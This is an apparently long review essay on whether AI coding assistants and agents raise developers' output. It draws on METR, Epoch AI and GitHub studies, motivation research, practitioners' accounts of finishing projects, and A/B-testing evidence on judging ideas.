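The time savings depend on the language model's guesses. METR compared these guesses with only 34 human estimates, and the two were typically within a factor of two or three of each other. When METR asked several staff members how much faster they had worked with Claude Code on particular days, all of them gave lower figures than the model had, even though people often overestimate how much AI helps them.

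Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, applied a similar method to the public repository of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Epoch AI had three language models estimate how long each merged pull request would have taken one experienced engineer without AI, and used the middle estimate. It then added up the hours for each day on which any of 41 core contributors worked. In the second quarter of 2026, the total exceeded 24 hours on 8% of those days, up from 2% a year earlier.

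The 2% represents only about two days out of 101. The figure then stayed at or below 1% for the rest of 2025 before rising to 5% in early 2026, so the recent increase is clearer than it looks in the yearly comparison. The models agreed closely on which pull requests were bigger but not on how big they were. For a typical pull request, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI treats the result as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or something different.

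Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate the gain in value from Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code. The gain is the square root of 8, or 2.83 times, if coding used to take half of a researcher's time and value depends on code and other work in the same way that it depends on pull requests and documents in METR's example. Kwa's best guess is lower, about 2.5 times, because AI may write longer code and people may use AI for work of little value. Kwa's examples of such work at METR include a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on one another, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for a single check. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

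### From managing projects to coding

Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, observed what people did when they got an AI assistant, rather than surveying them. In 2022 GitHub began offering free Copilot to maintainers of the most popular open-source projects, chosen by a secret ranking. Maintainers just inside the cutoff should have been much like those just outside it, so a difference in what they did afterwards could be due to Copilot. The records cover July 2022 to July 2024, when Copilot was mainly an autocomplete tool.

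Among maintainers who qualified, coding's share of recorded activity was 5.4 percentage points higher, and project management's share was 10 points lower. Project management here includes answering users' reports, planning the project and reviewing other people's changes. These maintainers also worked with fewer people and got involved in about 15 more repositories that were new to them.

If review and planning hold back finished software, people should move the time they save on coding to those steps. These maintainers appear to have shifted toward coding instead. Part of that shift could come from counting actions instead of hours, since people who code faster take more coding actions in the same time. If coding was 44% of someone's actions and those actions rose by a quarter, coding's share would rise to 49.5% without any change in how they spent their time. But Hoffmann and colleagues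 report that the result held for the number of actions as well as the shares.

The size of the shift is hard to believe. Free access raised the share of maintainers who ever used Copilot from about 10% to 16%. Project management was about 40% of activity, so even if every maintainer who used Copilot had stopped managing projects, the average would have fallen by about 6.5 points, not the reported 10. Either the records missed a lot of Copilot use, or the maintainers on each side of the cutoff differed in some other way. The study is therefore better evidence for the direction of the change than for its size.

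Less project management may also be good. Maintainers often complain that it leaves them too little time to code, and some of the drop may come from developers asking Copilot questions that they used to ask one another. But Copilot can't replace the choir developer's equivalent of answering users' reports, which is finding out what singers want.

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) contrasts individuals' wider exploration with a narrowing of what projects produced. It describes a study by Yeverechyahu and colleagues that compared packages in Python and Rust, which Copilot supported, with packages in R and Haskell, which it did not. The supported packages moved towards small improvements and away from major new capabilities. Both results could be true if developers visit more projects and make a small change to each.

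### Work in unfamiliar languages

Agents let developers build things in programming languages they don't know. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, followed 5,346 GitHub developers and dated each one's first use of Claude Code to the first commit that listed it as co-author. They compared developers who had started using it with those who would start later.

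Developers had used an average of 0.9 languages before they started using an AI coding assistant. In the month they started, they used 2.5 more than expected, about 1.2 of which did not appear in their earlier records. The excess fell to 1.2 languages the next month and 0.7 the month after. Within two months, they were taking up new languages at the normal rate again.

Quispe and Xu checked whether they were only counting the agent's own work. When they removed every commit that credited Claude, developers still used 1.7 more languages in the first month, although some of the remaining commits may have involved unacknowledged AI help. They also tried false starting dates a year earlier and found no change.

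None of these checks can show that Claude Code caused the developers to branch out. A developer who decides to make a phone app in an unfamiliar language has a good reason to install an agent, so the choice of project would explain both the agent and the language. Quispe and Xu acknowledge this and call their results associations. The jump in languages is also a poor measure of how many projects people took on, because a single web app can need one language for its pages, another for its server and a third for its setup scripts.

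The result does suggest that people used agents for projects outside their usual work, whether or not the agents gave them the idea. Quispe and Xu distinguish what a developer can deliver with an agent from what the developer could write alone, so the result doesn't mean people learned the languages. The first commit in a new language also doesn't show whether the developer finished anything. If the choir developer starts a phone version in an unfamiliar language and abandons it, the records will still show a new language.

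### Junior developers and creative projects

In *Task Efficiency and Signaling in the Age of GenAI*, Ye (2025) studied developers who worked on open-source projects for American public companies. Copilot helped more with some programming languages than with others, so Ye compared developers who usually used those languages against developers who didn't, before and after Copilot's launch in June 2022.

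Senior developers, meaning those with longer histories on GitHub, coded more. Junior developers did not code more, but their projects appeared to become more valuable. New projects by all-junior teams with high exposure to AI were worth 14% more to their companies. Replacing one junior with a senior in a team of five lowered a project's value by about 12%, almost erasing that gain.

Ye's explanation is that juniors contribute to public projects partly to impress future employers. Once AI can write competent code for anyone, code is weaker evidence of skill, so juniors put more effort into creative work. Job records partly support this. Among juniors with high exposure to AI, those who had already started projects for their employer became more likely to get promoted by moving to another company, while those who had not became more likely to take a lower position when they moved.

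The evidence that juniors moved to more creative projects is weaker than the evidence that seniors coded more. Juniors did not start more new projects, and the increase in novelty of all-junior teams' projects was not statistically significant. Ye estimated each project's value from the change in the company's share price when the project became public, but many other things can move a large company's share price on the same day. Most of the juniors also already had several years' experience.

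The table separates what people said from what researchers observed.

| Source | Finding | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| METR survey | Speed gain of 3 times, value gain of 1.4 to 2 times | Self-report |
| Anthropic survey | 27% of work with Claude would not have happened otherwise | Self-report |
| METR transcripts | Tasks done 1.5 to 13 times as fast | Observed work; AI estimate of the time by hand |
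| Epoch AI | More days with over 24 hours of unaided work | Observed work; AI estimate of the time by hand |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | More coding, less project management, more new repositories | Observed behaviour |
| Quispe and Xu | More programming languages | Observed behaviour |
| Ye | Seniors code more; juniors' projects are worth more | Observed behaviour; value inferred from share prices |

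The observed changes in behaviour make it more believable that AI affects which tasks people choose. Only the self-reports directly address whether people would have done the work anyway, because activity records don't show which project a developer would have chosen without AI.

### The value of exploring, learning and small tools

Defenders of these extra projects can reply that counting releases or downloads misses much of their value. The chart of how often the tenors practise may have only one user, the conductor, who looks at it before every rehearsal. A prototype that the developer throws away after an evening may have saved a month of work by showing that singers don't want the feature.

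Even tasks of little use have some value if people choose them sensibly. Kwa points out that most people at METR are less than 25 times as fast with AI on such tasks. If a task would take 25 hours by hand but takes one hour with AI, a sensible person would do it only if it were worth at least as much as anything else they could do in that hour. The task may therefore be worth as little as 4% of what its size suggests, but no less. This minimum doesn't hold if people misjudge a task's value or code mainly because it is fun.

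The value of learning is harder to estimate. Hoffmann and colleagues found that maintainers with free Copilot tried about 22% more new programming languages, and that jobs using these languages tended to pay more. Using the median salary for each language, they estimated that this raised earning potential by $1,683 a year. That is probably too high for someone who has made only a few commits in a language, since employers pay for skill. Ye's job records are better evidence that exploring can help a career, because the juniors who had started projects got better jobs. However, they had started those projects before Copilot's launch, when a working project was harder to make and so may have impressed employers more.

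The value gain in METR's survey may already include these benefits. METR told participants to count whatever they, their team or their managers would find valuable, so someone who valued a private dashboard or a new skill could have counted it. But the questions were about people's jobs, so they did not cover what the choir developer gets from building an app in the evenings.

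## Experiments and surveys on motivation

Many people program because they enjoy solving problems and getting better at a craft. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (Mali, Leinonen and Edwards, 2026) cites a survey of 684 open-source developers in which about 73% said they always or frequently lost track of time while programming. If AI takes over the part they enjoy, people who program for enjoyment may have less reason to build anything, even if they could now build it faster.

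Lower motivation could limit output even if no step were slow and nobody ran out of ideas. Researchers have a good deal of evidence on whether AI makes programming less enjoyable, though it is mixed, and almost none on whether people finish fewer projects as a result.

### Autonomy, competence and relatedness

Intrinsic motivation is the wish to do something because the activity itself is rewarding. According to Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory, people stay motivated when they can meet three needs: autonomy (a sense of choosing their own actions), competence (feeling effective), and relatedness (feeling connected to other people).

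An agent could help meet each need or make it harder to meet. The choir developer loses some autonomy if the agent decides what happens when a singer switches from the tenor part to the bass, but gains some by being able to try designs that would once have taken weeks. Someone who has never written audio code may feel more competent once the player works, or less competent because they could not have made it alone. Developers have less contact with other programmers when they ask an agent instead of a colleague, but more contact with singers when the app is ready sooner.

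Developers describe effects in both directions. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), software engineering students who had relied heavily on AI called their work empty, and one said of their group, "None of us felt like we knew more than the AI did". A senior developer in *Human-AI Programming Role Optimization* (2025) felt that AI had, paradoxically, given them more autonomy. The theory predicts that motivation will fall where AI leaves these needs less satisfied, not that it will fall in general, and researchers have to measure where that happens.

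### Boredom after an AI-assisted task

The largest experiments on AI and motivation used office tasks rather than programming. Wu et al. (2025), in *Scientific Reports*, ran four studies with more than 3,500 participants, who did tasks such as writing a Facebook post, drafting an email, brainstorming ideas or reviewing a subordinate's performance. Some participants used ChatGPT for one task and then did a different task without it, while others did both unaided (Braun, 2025, *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*).

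AI improved participants' work. Performance reviews, for example, were longer, more analytical and more helpful in tone. But when participants then did a task without AI, their intrinsic motivation fell by an average of 11% and their boredom rose by 20%, according to the researchers' summary, republished by the American Association for Physician Leadership as *Research*. Motivation and boredom stayed about the same among people who worked without AI throughout.

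Percentage changes in ratings like these are hard to interpret because they depend on how the scale is numbered. If someone's motivation falls from 5 to 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, that is a drop of 11%. If the same scale is numbered from 0 to 6, the drop is 14%. In both cases motivation falls by about half a point, which is noticeable but moderate.

Participants felt less in control while using AI and regained their sense of control when they later worked alone. Their motivation was lower when they worked alone, so a loss of autonomy cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers think AI removes the most demanding and therefore most stimulating parts of a task, and that working alone afterwards feels dull by contrast.

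If the same happens in programming, it could affect the steps that AI has not sped up. After an evening with an agent, the choir developer still has to watch singers try the app and write to other choirs, and those jobs may now feel more tedious. However, the participants were doing short tasks set by someone else, and the drop appeared on the next task. A developer's interest in their own project could change differently over several months. Developers who declined to work without AI in METR's follow-up trial may also have found work without AI more tedious, although wanting to save time would also explain their refusal.

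### Deep focus and control

Mali and colleagues surveyed 48 programmers, including 33 software engineers, between June and September 2026. Participants rated how much they agreed with 26 statements, once for programming with AI and once for programming without it. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| I enter a deep focus state where time passes unnoticed | 4.25 | 3.02 |
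| I have control over the design of the code | 4.54 | 3.38 |
| I talk through technical problems with colleagues | 4.00 | 3.06 |
| I lose track of what a piece of code is supposed to do | 2.85 | 3.73 |
| I solve challenging problems without any other person's help | 3.85 | 4.06 (not statistically significant) |
| I solve problems that matter to users or a project | 4.31 | 4.00 (not statistically significant) |

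The ratings suggest less autonomy and less relatedness. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 62% of developers found code review less of a mentoring opportunity than before. Solo developers have less mentoring to lose, since they may never have had a reviewer.

The result for competence is less clear. Respondents said they solved hard problems about as often with AI as without, which is evidence against the claim that AI takes the problem-solving away. But the survey statement only ruled out help from other people, so respondents could agree with it even if an agent had solved the problem.

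Across all 26 statements, programmers with at least five years' experience rated programming with AI 0.64 points less favorably than programming without it, compared with 0.10 points for less experienced programmers. There were only 14 people in the less experienced group, and most had programmed without AI for two years or less, so they had less to miss. Nine other people who had never programmed with AI expected a drop of 1.27 points, compared with the 0.48 that users reported. People may expect programming with AI to be more unpleasant than it is, or those who would dislike it most may avoid it.

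### Whose app it is

A developer who feels that an app is their own may be more likely to come back and fix it. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, tested how AI affects this feeling. They assigned computer science students either ChatGPT or ordinary web search for three short problems in C. Among the 55 students analyzed, those with ChatGPT scored 89% and those with web search scored 69%. But the ChatGPT users considered only 45% of their code their own, compared with 81% in the web search group.

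Students also feel limited ownership of whole applications they build with agents. Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Is This Code Mine?*, surveyed 33 students who had worked in pairs to build an app of their choice with agents. The median student took credit for half of the ideas but only a fifth of the code. Just 27% agreed that the code was truly theirs, although 52% would put the project in their portfolio. The students had one week and a target of 100,000 lines, so the rush may explain some of their detachment. Those who had read more of the agent's code felt more ownership, but this may be because the students who cared most chose to read more.

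Having come up with the ideas may be enough to keep a developer going. The choir developer can be proud of working out what singers need without caring who wrote the loop button. Dependence on the agent is still a practical difficulty, since 55% of the students in Pinto and colleagues' study said they could not change the code without it.

In *The Vibe Paradox*, Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) tried to measure motivation while people worked. Eleven students wore headsets that recorded electrical activity in the brain during two 20-minute sessions. They used an agent that edited files itself in one session and a chatbot whose suggestions they could apply by hand in the other. Each student worked once on their own project and once on unfamiliar code. The researchers measured motivation by comparing activity on the left and right sides of the front of the brain, because relatively more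 activity on the left is associated with wanting to approach something. A score of zero means the two sides were equally active.

Among students working on their own projects, the median score was 0.38 for those who used the chatbot and −0.04 for those who used the agent. Schutz and colleagues conclude that the agent left people indifferent to the outcome even when the project was their own, and call this "interest atrophy".

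This conclusion is much too strong for the data. Only five students used the agent on their own project, and the headset failed for two of them, so the score of −0.04 comes from three people. The score of 0.38 comes from six different people. "Atrophy" also implies a decline over time, which two short sessions cannot show. Students' brains also appeared to work harder on their own projects than on the unfamiliar code, whichever tool they used. Schutz and colleagues suggest that the students put more effort into understanding changes to software they cared about, which is hard to reconcile with indifference.

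### The strain of supervising agents

In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, 83% said agents reduced their workload. Yet half of all respondents both reported a lighter workload and rated at least five kinds of supervision as very or extremely demanding. The most common complaint, made by 59%, was about understanding and reviewing code they had not written.

AI coding assistants can reduce the amount of work while making each hour of it harder. Suppose a developer is building a choir app after work, and an agent replaces two hours of fairly easy coding with 40 minutes of careful checking. The developer saves 80 minutes but may not be able to face careful checking after a day at the office. Engineers quoted in *Human Oversight and Overload* (2026) described growing mental fatigue from repeatedly asking an AI for a usable result. *Theory of Developer Momentum*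 (2026) reports that the programmer Keith Adams misses being deeply immersed in a problem and compares working with agents to being an air-traffic controller because of the constant interruptions.

How tiring AI is seems to depend on how people use it. In Schutz and colleagues' recordings, mental load was higher with the agent than with the chatbot on both kinds of project. In Bergh and Vassar's study, students who used a chatbot for small exercises reported a smaller rise in effort from one problem to the next than students without AI. A short function is easier to check than an agent's work, which may change many files at once.

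Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and April 2025, and 95 people answered both times. Respondents rated AI's effect on their work on a five-point scale, where 3 meant no change. The average rating fell from 3.57 to 3.35 for flow, meaning uninterrupted concentration, and from 3.75 to 3.56 for mental effort. Both were still above 3, so on average engineers thought AI had improved these parts of their work. Mali and colleagues note that neither decline was statistically significant, although the share of people who rated AI's effect as negative on at least one aspect of their experience rose from 14% to 27%. The second survey took place just as supervised agents were arriving, so it provides little evidence about the strain of using them.

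### Developers who enjoy building more with AI

Developers can give AI the parts of programming they dislike. Mali and colleagues cite a survey of 481 programmers who most wanted to hand over writing tests and documentation, and least wanted to give up building new features, which they enjoyed most. Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues (2026) questioned 22 developers at the software company SAP for *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*. All of them agreed that AI helps with monotonous tasks, with an average rating of 4.50 out of 5, and most said it made their work less strenuous. But when asked whether it made them feel "more fulfilled", they gave an average rating of 2.91, and ten disagreed.

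People who use agents tend to be more enthusiastic. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 72% said that agents made coding more enjoyable. Experienced developers in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) rated their enjoyment of coding with agents, compared with coding without them, at an average of 5.11 out of 6. One said it felt "like rediscovering computers again for the first time". Surveys of current users leave out people who tried agents and stopped using them, so these figures probably overstate how much a typical developer would enjoy using agents. However, practitioners quoted in *Coding With AI* (2025) say that AI undermines the enjoyment of programming, because they had found satisfaction in working through problems by hand.

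AI can also make projects easier to start. Mali et al. and Brandebusemeyer et al. both describe an early study of Copilot in which most of the 24 participants preferred the tool because it gave them a useful starting point, even though it did not clearly help them complete more tasks. A developer who keeps putting off the choir app may need only a rough first version to get going. If so, people would start more projects but might still abandon many of them.

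AI assistants may increase motivation among people who mainly want the result, some of whom may have had an idea for years but lacked the skill or patience to build it. The larger percentage gains among less active developers on GitHub fit this explanation, although those developers may also have had less time. Beginners may become more motivated too. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation* describes research in which a programming environment with a language model appeared to meet students' psychological needs and increase their motivation and skill.

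Even people who love the craft may be able to keep most of their enjoyment by staying involved. Lee, Yin and Jia conclude that active, collaborative use of AI may preserve workers' sense of agency and competence. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* reports that writers could be less satisfied, and produce worse work, when they were passive in the early creative stage, and that stronger writers may suffer more. The choir developer could therefore design the player and write the interesting audio code by hand, and leave the installation settings to an agent. Someone building in their own time can divide the work however they like, whereas an employee may have to use agents as the company wishes.

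### Whether enjoyment changes how much people finish

A developer who dislikes working with agents can still code by hand, so AI reduces how much they build only if it also makes coding by hand less attractive.

Suppose two people each value an hour of free time at 1 point, and the choir app takes 40 hours to build by hand or 10 with an agent. The first person cares only about the result, which they value at 20 points. Building the app by hand would leave them 20 points behind, but using an agent leaves them 10 points ahead, so they build it with the agent. The second person values the app at only 2 points but gets 1.2 points of enjoyment from each hour of coding, so building it by hand leaves them 10 points ahead (2 + 48 − 40). If supervising an agent gives them only 0.2 points an hour, using one would leave them 6 points behind (2 + 2 − 10), so they still build the app by hand.

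In this example, AI adds one app and removes none. The person who enjoys coding would give up only if their enjoyment of coding by hand fell by more than about a fifth, from 1.2 points an hour to below 0.95. That might happen if they kept thinking that an agent could do the job in a quarter of the time, or if using agents at work had made unaided coding feel dull. In their experiments, Wu et al. measured how people felt about unaided work after using AI, and found an 11% drop in ratings. That is smaller than a fifth, but a change in a rating does not translate directly into a change in the value of an hour.

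None of these studies measured both changes in people's motivation and how many projects those people later finished. The closest evidence comes from assigned tasks. Schutz and colleagues found no significant difference in how much work students completed with the agent and with the chatbot, but a study of 11 students could have missed a large difference. Bergh and Vassar's students felt less ownership with AI but scored higher. Neither result shows whether developers keep working after three weeks on a project that nobody is waiting for and that they are free to stop.

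The average rise in releases on GitHub suggests that a loss of motivation has not cancelled out the gains for a typical adopter. But the average could hide a fall among people who program for the craft, especially if those who lost interest in building never adopted an agent.

A study could settle the question by recruiting people who already build software in their spare time and asking them beforehand what they enjoy about it. Researchers would randomly assign some to delegate whole features to an agent and others to write the main code themselves, with AI help for the rest. Letting both groups use AI should avoid many of the refusals that spoiled METR's follow-up. Participants would report weekly how much they wanted to continue, and after a year the researchers would count the projects each person had started, released and kept working on.

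The study would have to be large because people abandon many side projects for other reasons. If 30% of people in one group finished a project and 20% in the other did, researchers would need about 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If motivation helps explain the productivity paradox, people who build for the pleasure of coding should finish fewer projects when they delegate whole features to AI, and they should lose interest before they stop working on a project. If they lose interest but finish just as many projects, AI has made their hobby less enjoyable without reducing what they build.

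## Practitioners' accounts of deciding what to build and finishing it

A developer who enjoys working with agents and has free evenings still has to decide what to make. Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, thinks this decision now slows software development more than coding does. In a July 2025 letter to readers, *How to Get Through the Product Management Bottleneck*, Ng compared coding agents to the typewriter, which made writing easier but left people stuck on what to write, and said that programmers now have "builder's block".

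Product management is the work of deciding what to build. By Amdahl's law, faster coding soon stops helping a team if these decisions take as long as before.

Ng's remedy is to make decisions as fast as agents write code. He values product managers who understand users well enough to decide by gut feeling, and who keep correcting that feeling as they learn more. When his team could not agree which of four features users would prefer, it surveyed about 1,000 users, and the answers contradicted his guess. Because surveys can be flawed and take time, he advises using the answers to improve one's understanding of users and deciding from that, rather than simply building whatever wins. He accepts that this approach does not work for systems that make huge numbers of small decisions, such as which advertisement to show on each page.

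The example fits Ng's argument poorly, because without the slow survey he would have gone with a guess that most users disagreed with. He writes that good product managers are right "a lot of the time" but gives no figures.

### Finding, judging, choosing and finishing

Deciding what to build involves several tasks, and faster coding affects each differently. People often include finishing among them, although it comes after the decision.

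| Task | In the choir app | What faster coding changes |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a problem | Noticing that singers keep losing their recordings | Very little |
| Judging an idea | Working out whether singers would use an app instead of a shared folder | Singers can try a rough version sooner |
| Choosing among ideas | Deciding whether slow playback, looping or a phone version comes first | More ideas become affordable, so the choice gets harder |
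| Finishing | Fixing the last faults, writing instructions and getting singers to install it | An agent can fix faults, but the developer still has to persuade singers |

Alex Yumashev, who runs the software company Jitbit, describes the first two tasks in *Coding was never the bottleneck* (2026). He says a new feature starts when several customers describe the same problem in different words and someone notices the pattern. Deciding whether the feature should exist is the slow part, because it might solve one customer's problem but disrupt another's work, or add a setting that the company has to support for fifteen years. He says developers used to be fairly sure about a feature before spending three weeks coding it, but weak ideas also seem worth building now that coding takes an afternoon.

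Yumashev puts coding at 5% of the work of running the business. Taken literally, this means even instant coding would let Yumashev get only about 5% more done. But Yumashev also reports that the company now fixes old bugs it had put off and makes tedious changes it could not justify before. Coding must have been the obstacle for those, because the company already knew it wanted them. Similarly, jmmv (2026) describes in *One week with Claude Code* returning to a neglected blogging service and asking the agent for a way to delete comments, which was dull to write but obviously useful. The agent got it nearly right on the first attempt.

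In Aha!'s *I do not like myself for being the bottleneck now*, a product manager describes making colleagues wait. The main difficulty is choosing what to build. The team now considers ideas it would once have dismissed as too slow to build, so the manager has more of them to compare.

### From five unfinished projects to fifty

In *Too Easy to Start*, the developer danmaps describes going from five half-finished projects and 45 ideas to 50 half-finished projects with AI. Most run, but they lack testing, documentation, users and any plan for finding users. The effort of starting used to filter out weak ideas, and danmaps now tries to replace that filter with rules: work on at most three projects at a time, archive or advance every stalled project each week, and finish something before starting anything new.

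Limiting the number of projects in progress can help. Suppose a developer has three projects that each need ten evenings. Working on one at a time, the developer finishes them after 10, 20 and 30 evenings. Rotating among them each evening, the developer finishes nothing until evening 28. If work or family leaves no time for the projects after evening 20, the developer who rotated has no finished programs instead of two.

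Agents can also lead people away from the problem they set out to solve. *The solution might be cancelling my AI subscription* (Willison, 2026) discusses a post by the developer David Wilson, who listed more than 16 projects he had made with AI, most of which he had not meant to build. Wilson would ask for a quick script and have something much larger an hour later, usually with the original problem still unsolved. Willison, also a developer, recognised the pattern. An agent can produce a program with tests and documentation in under an hour, but one person can look after only a limited number of such programs.

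Other developers report the reverse. One person with ADHD, quoted in a collection of posts by Willison (2026), was finishing side projects for the first time because the projects worked "before I get bored of them". In another post from the collection, Zohaib Rauf describes becoming "a finisher" by working out a written specification with a chatbot, then giving it to a coding tool. Aaron Boodman estimated a gain of only 15–20% on work he knew well, but said he would never have done many of his other projects without AI.

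These accounts are good evidence that a project can survive because it works before its author loses interest, or stall because another one has become so easy to start. They can't show which is more common. People are more likely to write about a dramatic change than about finishing two small programs a year as before, and some of the writers have a commercial interest in the subject. Aha! sells software for planning products, and Ng's company teaches people about AI.

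The accounts also don't compare how many projects people finished before and after they started using AI, which is the comparison that matters most for the productivity paradox. We know that danmaps went from five unfinished projects to fifty, but not how many danmaps finished per year before or after AI. Someone who used to finish one project a year and now finishes two, while abandoning dozens, has doubled their output but may still feel they finish nothing.

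Company data give some support to the idea that starting has become easier than finishing. An O'Reilly article reports that CircleCI, which runs automatic builds and tests for software teams, analyzed 28 million of these runs. Activity rose by 59%, but for the median team it fell by 7% on the main branch, the version of the code prepared for release. The article also describes a Harvard Business School study of 78 workers doing tasks outside their expertise. AI helped them about equally with brainstorming, but those furthest from their own field did 13% worse than the experts at carrying out the work. AI may therefore help the choir developer more with planning an audio player than with faults that only an audio programmer would notice.

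### How often ideas turn out to be good

Judging ideas matters because most of them are not good. Large websites have measured how often ideas work by running A/B tests, which randomly assign users to the current version or a changed one. Kohavi, Crook and colleagues (2009) reported in *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* that only about a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the measure they were meant to improve. Another third made no significant difference, and the rest made it worse.

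Fewer than half of new features succeeded at Amazon too, where it was common to test every one. This suggests that success rates aren't low only because teams test the ideas they are least sure about. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) lists even lower published estimates of 15% for Microsoft's search engine Bing, 10% for Netflix and Booking.com, and 8% for Airbnb's search. These products had already been improved for years, so the easy gains were probably gone. A new choir app may have more obvious improvements left. But the companies were testing changes to products people already used, whereas the choir developer doesn't yet know if anyone wants the app.

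People are bad at telling good ideas from bad ones. Before Microsoft tested six designs for a house-search box, 21 people tried to pick the winner and three succeeded, about as many as would by guessing at random. Kohavi and his Microsoft colleagues also offered a polo shirt to anyone who could predict at least six of eight test results, each with three possible answers. More than 200 people entered and nobody won. The entrants averaged 2.3 correct answers, when random guessing would average 2.7. These results are a problem for Ng's advice to trust an informed gut feeling. However, an A/B test often compares two reasonable versions of one page, and a good product manager may do better on bigger questions.

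### Ten times as many features

Suppose a developer builds nine features a year by hand. Three are good and add one point of value each, three make no difference, and three do harm and take away one point each. With AI, the developer builds 90 features in the same proportions.

| Features built | Test them all and keep the good ones | Launch them all untested |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | +3 points | 0 points |
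| 90 | +30 points | 0 points |

Ten times as many features bring ten times the value if the developer can test them all, but without tests the good and harmful ones cancel out, however many there are. The untested version also gets harder to maintain, since 90 features at ten minutes each per month take 15 hours.

The exact cancellation depends on the assumption that a harmful feature subtracts as much as a good one adds. If a good feature added two points and a harmful one subtracted one, launching all 90 untested would bring 30 points. That is ten times what launching nine untested would have brought before AI, but half of what the developer would get by testing all 90 and keeping the good ones. If AI speeds up building but not testing, the developer may still be able to test only nine. With good features worth one point each again, keeping the good ones among those nine and discarding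 the other 81 features would bring three points, the same as before AI. Choosing better candidates would then help. If half of the nine tested features were good instead of a third, the developer would gain 4.5 points on average.

Launching a feature and watching what happens is a poor substitute for a test. Microsoft once changed the rating system on its Office website from yes or no to five stars and lost more than 80% of the responses. Even with a drop that large, the company took eight months to detect the problem, analyse it and replace the system, so nobody is likely to notice a fall of 3%.

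Most solo developers can't run proper A/B tests because they have too few users. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer give this formula for the number of users each version needs:

n = 16σ² / δ²

σ² measures how much users vary, and δ is the smallest change worth detecting. With that many users, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a change of size δ. If 3.7% of visitors buy something and the developer wants to detect a rise of a tenth, to about 4.1%, each version needs 41,642 visitors. The choir has 40 singers, so each version would get 20. If half of the singers practise in a typical week, the test could reliably detect only changes of about 45 percentage points or more.

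Tests also produce false positives, which matter more when good ideas are rare. With enough users, about 6% of apparent improvements are false if a third of ideas succeed, and about 26% are false at Airbnb's success rate of 8%.

### Prototypes and early failure

The choir developer can learn a lot without statistics by watching five singers use a rough version. In slides for a Stanford course, Ng estimated that AI makes prototypes ten times faster to build but production software only about 50% faster, and suggested building 20 prototypes to see which work.

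Suppose a prototype takes 10 hours by hand, turning it into a finished app takes another 30, and one idea in three is good. A developer who tries out each prototype and finishes only the good ones spends 30 hours on three prototypes and 30 on finishing one, or 60 hours per good app. At Ng's speeds, a prototype takes one hour and finishing takes 20, so each good app takes 23 hours. If the developer used AI but finished every app before showing it to anyone, each good app would take 63 hours, slightly longer than coding by hand and trying out prototypes first.

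Failing sooner is therefore a gain. The developer Josh Cohenzadeh, whom Willison (2025) quotes, considers it "incredibly valuable" because many of his projects would once have taken months to reach the same point. Some of danmaps's unfinished projects may be useful failures too. If only a third of the 50 ideas are good, danmaps should abandon about 33 of them rather than leave all 50 undecided.

But Ng's slides also identify feedback as the new bottleneck. If each of the 40 singers will try one prototype a month and every prototype needs five singers, the choir can judge only eight a month, while an agent could build eight in a day. Cohenzadeh also expects users to become harder to attract as they get more choice, which fits the fall in average use of new apps.

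A rough version can also test an idea that experts dislike. At Amazon, an intern built an early version of a feature that based search results on customers' behavior, although the prevailing opinion was against it. Tests showed that it worked, and it eventually raised revenue by 3%.

### Asking AI what to build

If AI could judge ideas reliably, the developer would need far fewer trials, but the evidence from 2026 is strongest for AI's ability to propose ideas. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared students' ideas for new products costing less than $50 with ideas from GPT-4. Potential customers were more willing on average to buy the AI's products, and its ideas were seven times as likely to rank in the top 10%. More persuasive wording did not explain the difference, because people were no more willing to buy the students' products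 after AI rewrote the ideas.

The AI's ideas were also more alike. Using newer models, mixing models from different companies, or asking for a thousand ideas instead of a hundred made them more varied. Similarity matters less to a single developer, who needs only one good idea, than to developers as a group. If thousands ask the same model, many may build similar apps and compete for the same users. Saying that one would buy a product is also much easier than paying for it or using it every week.

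AI has done well at choosing among very different ventures. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested how well models could predict which of two technology projects would raise more money on Kickstarter, using 30 projects that were still raising funds. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordered about 79% of pairs correctly, compared with about 60% for the best human forecaster in a group of 346 managers and three trained investors. Combining human and AI judgments did not beat the best model alone.

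AI has done much worse at predicting A/B tests. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash screenshots from 330 real tests and asked which page had won. It scored 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A more expensive model did no better, and 15 human experts scored about 0. The AI did better on tests where it was confident, but this result did not replicate on new tests. On 33 confident predictions it was right 76% of the time, while always choosing the changed page would have been right 94% of the time. That sample was too small to be conclusive. Dooskin's company, Squoosh, sells such predictions, which makes the poor results more believable.

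Some Kickstarter projects raised hundreds of times as much as others, whereas an A/B test often compares two polished pages that perform almost equally well. AI may therefore be more useful for choosing between a choir app and a recipe app than for deciding where to put the play button. But a ranking only compares ideas with each other, so the best of 30 may still not be worth building.

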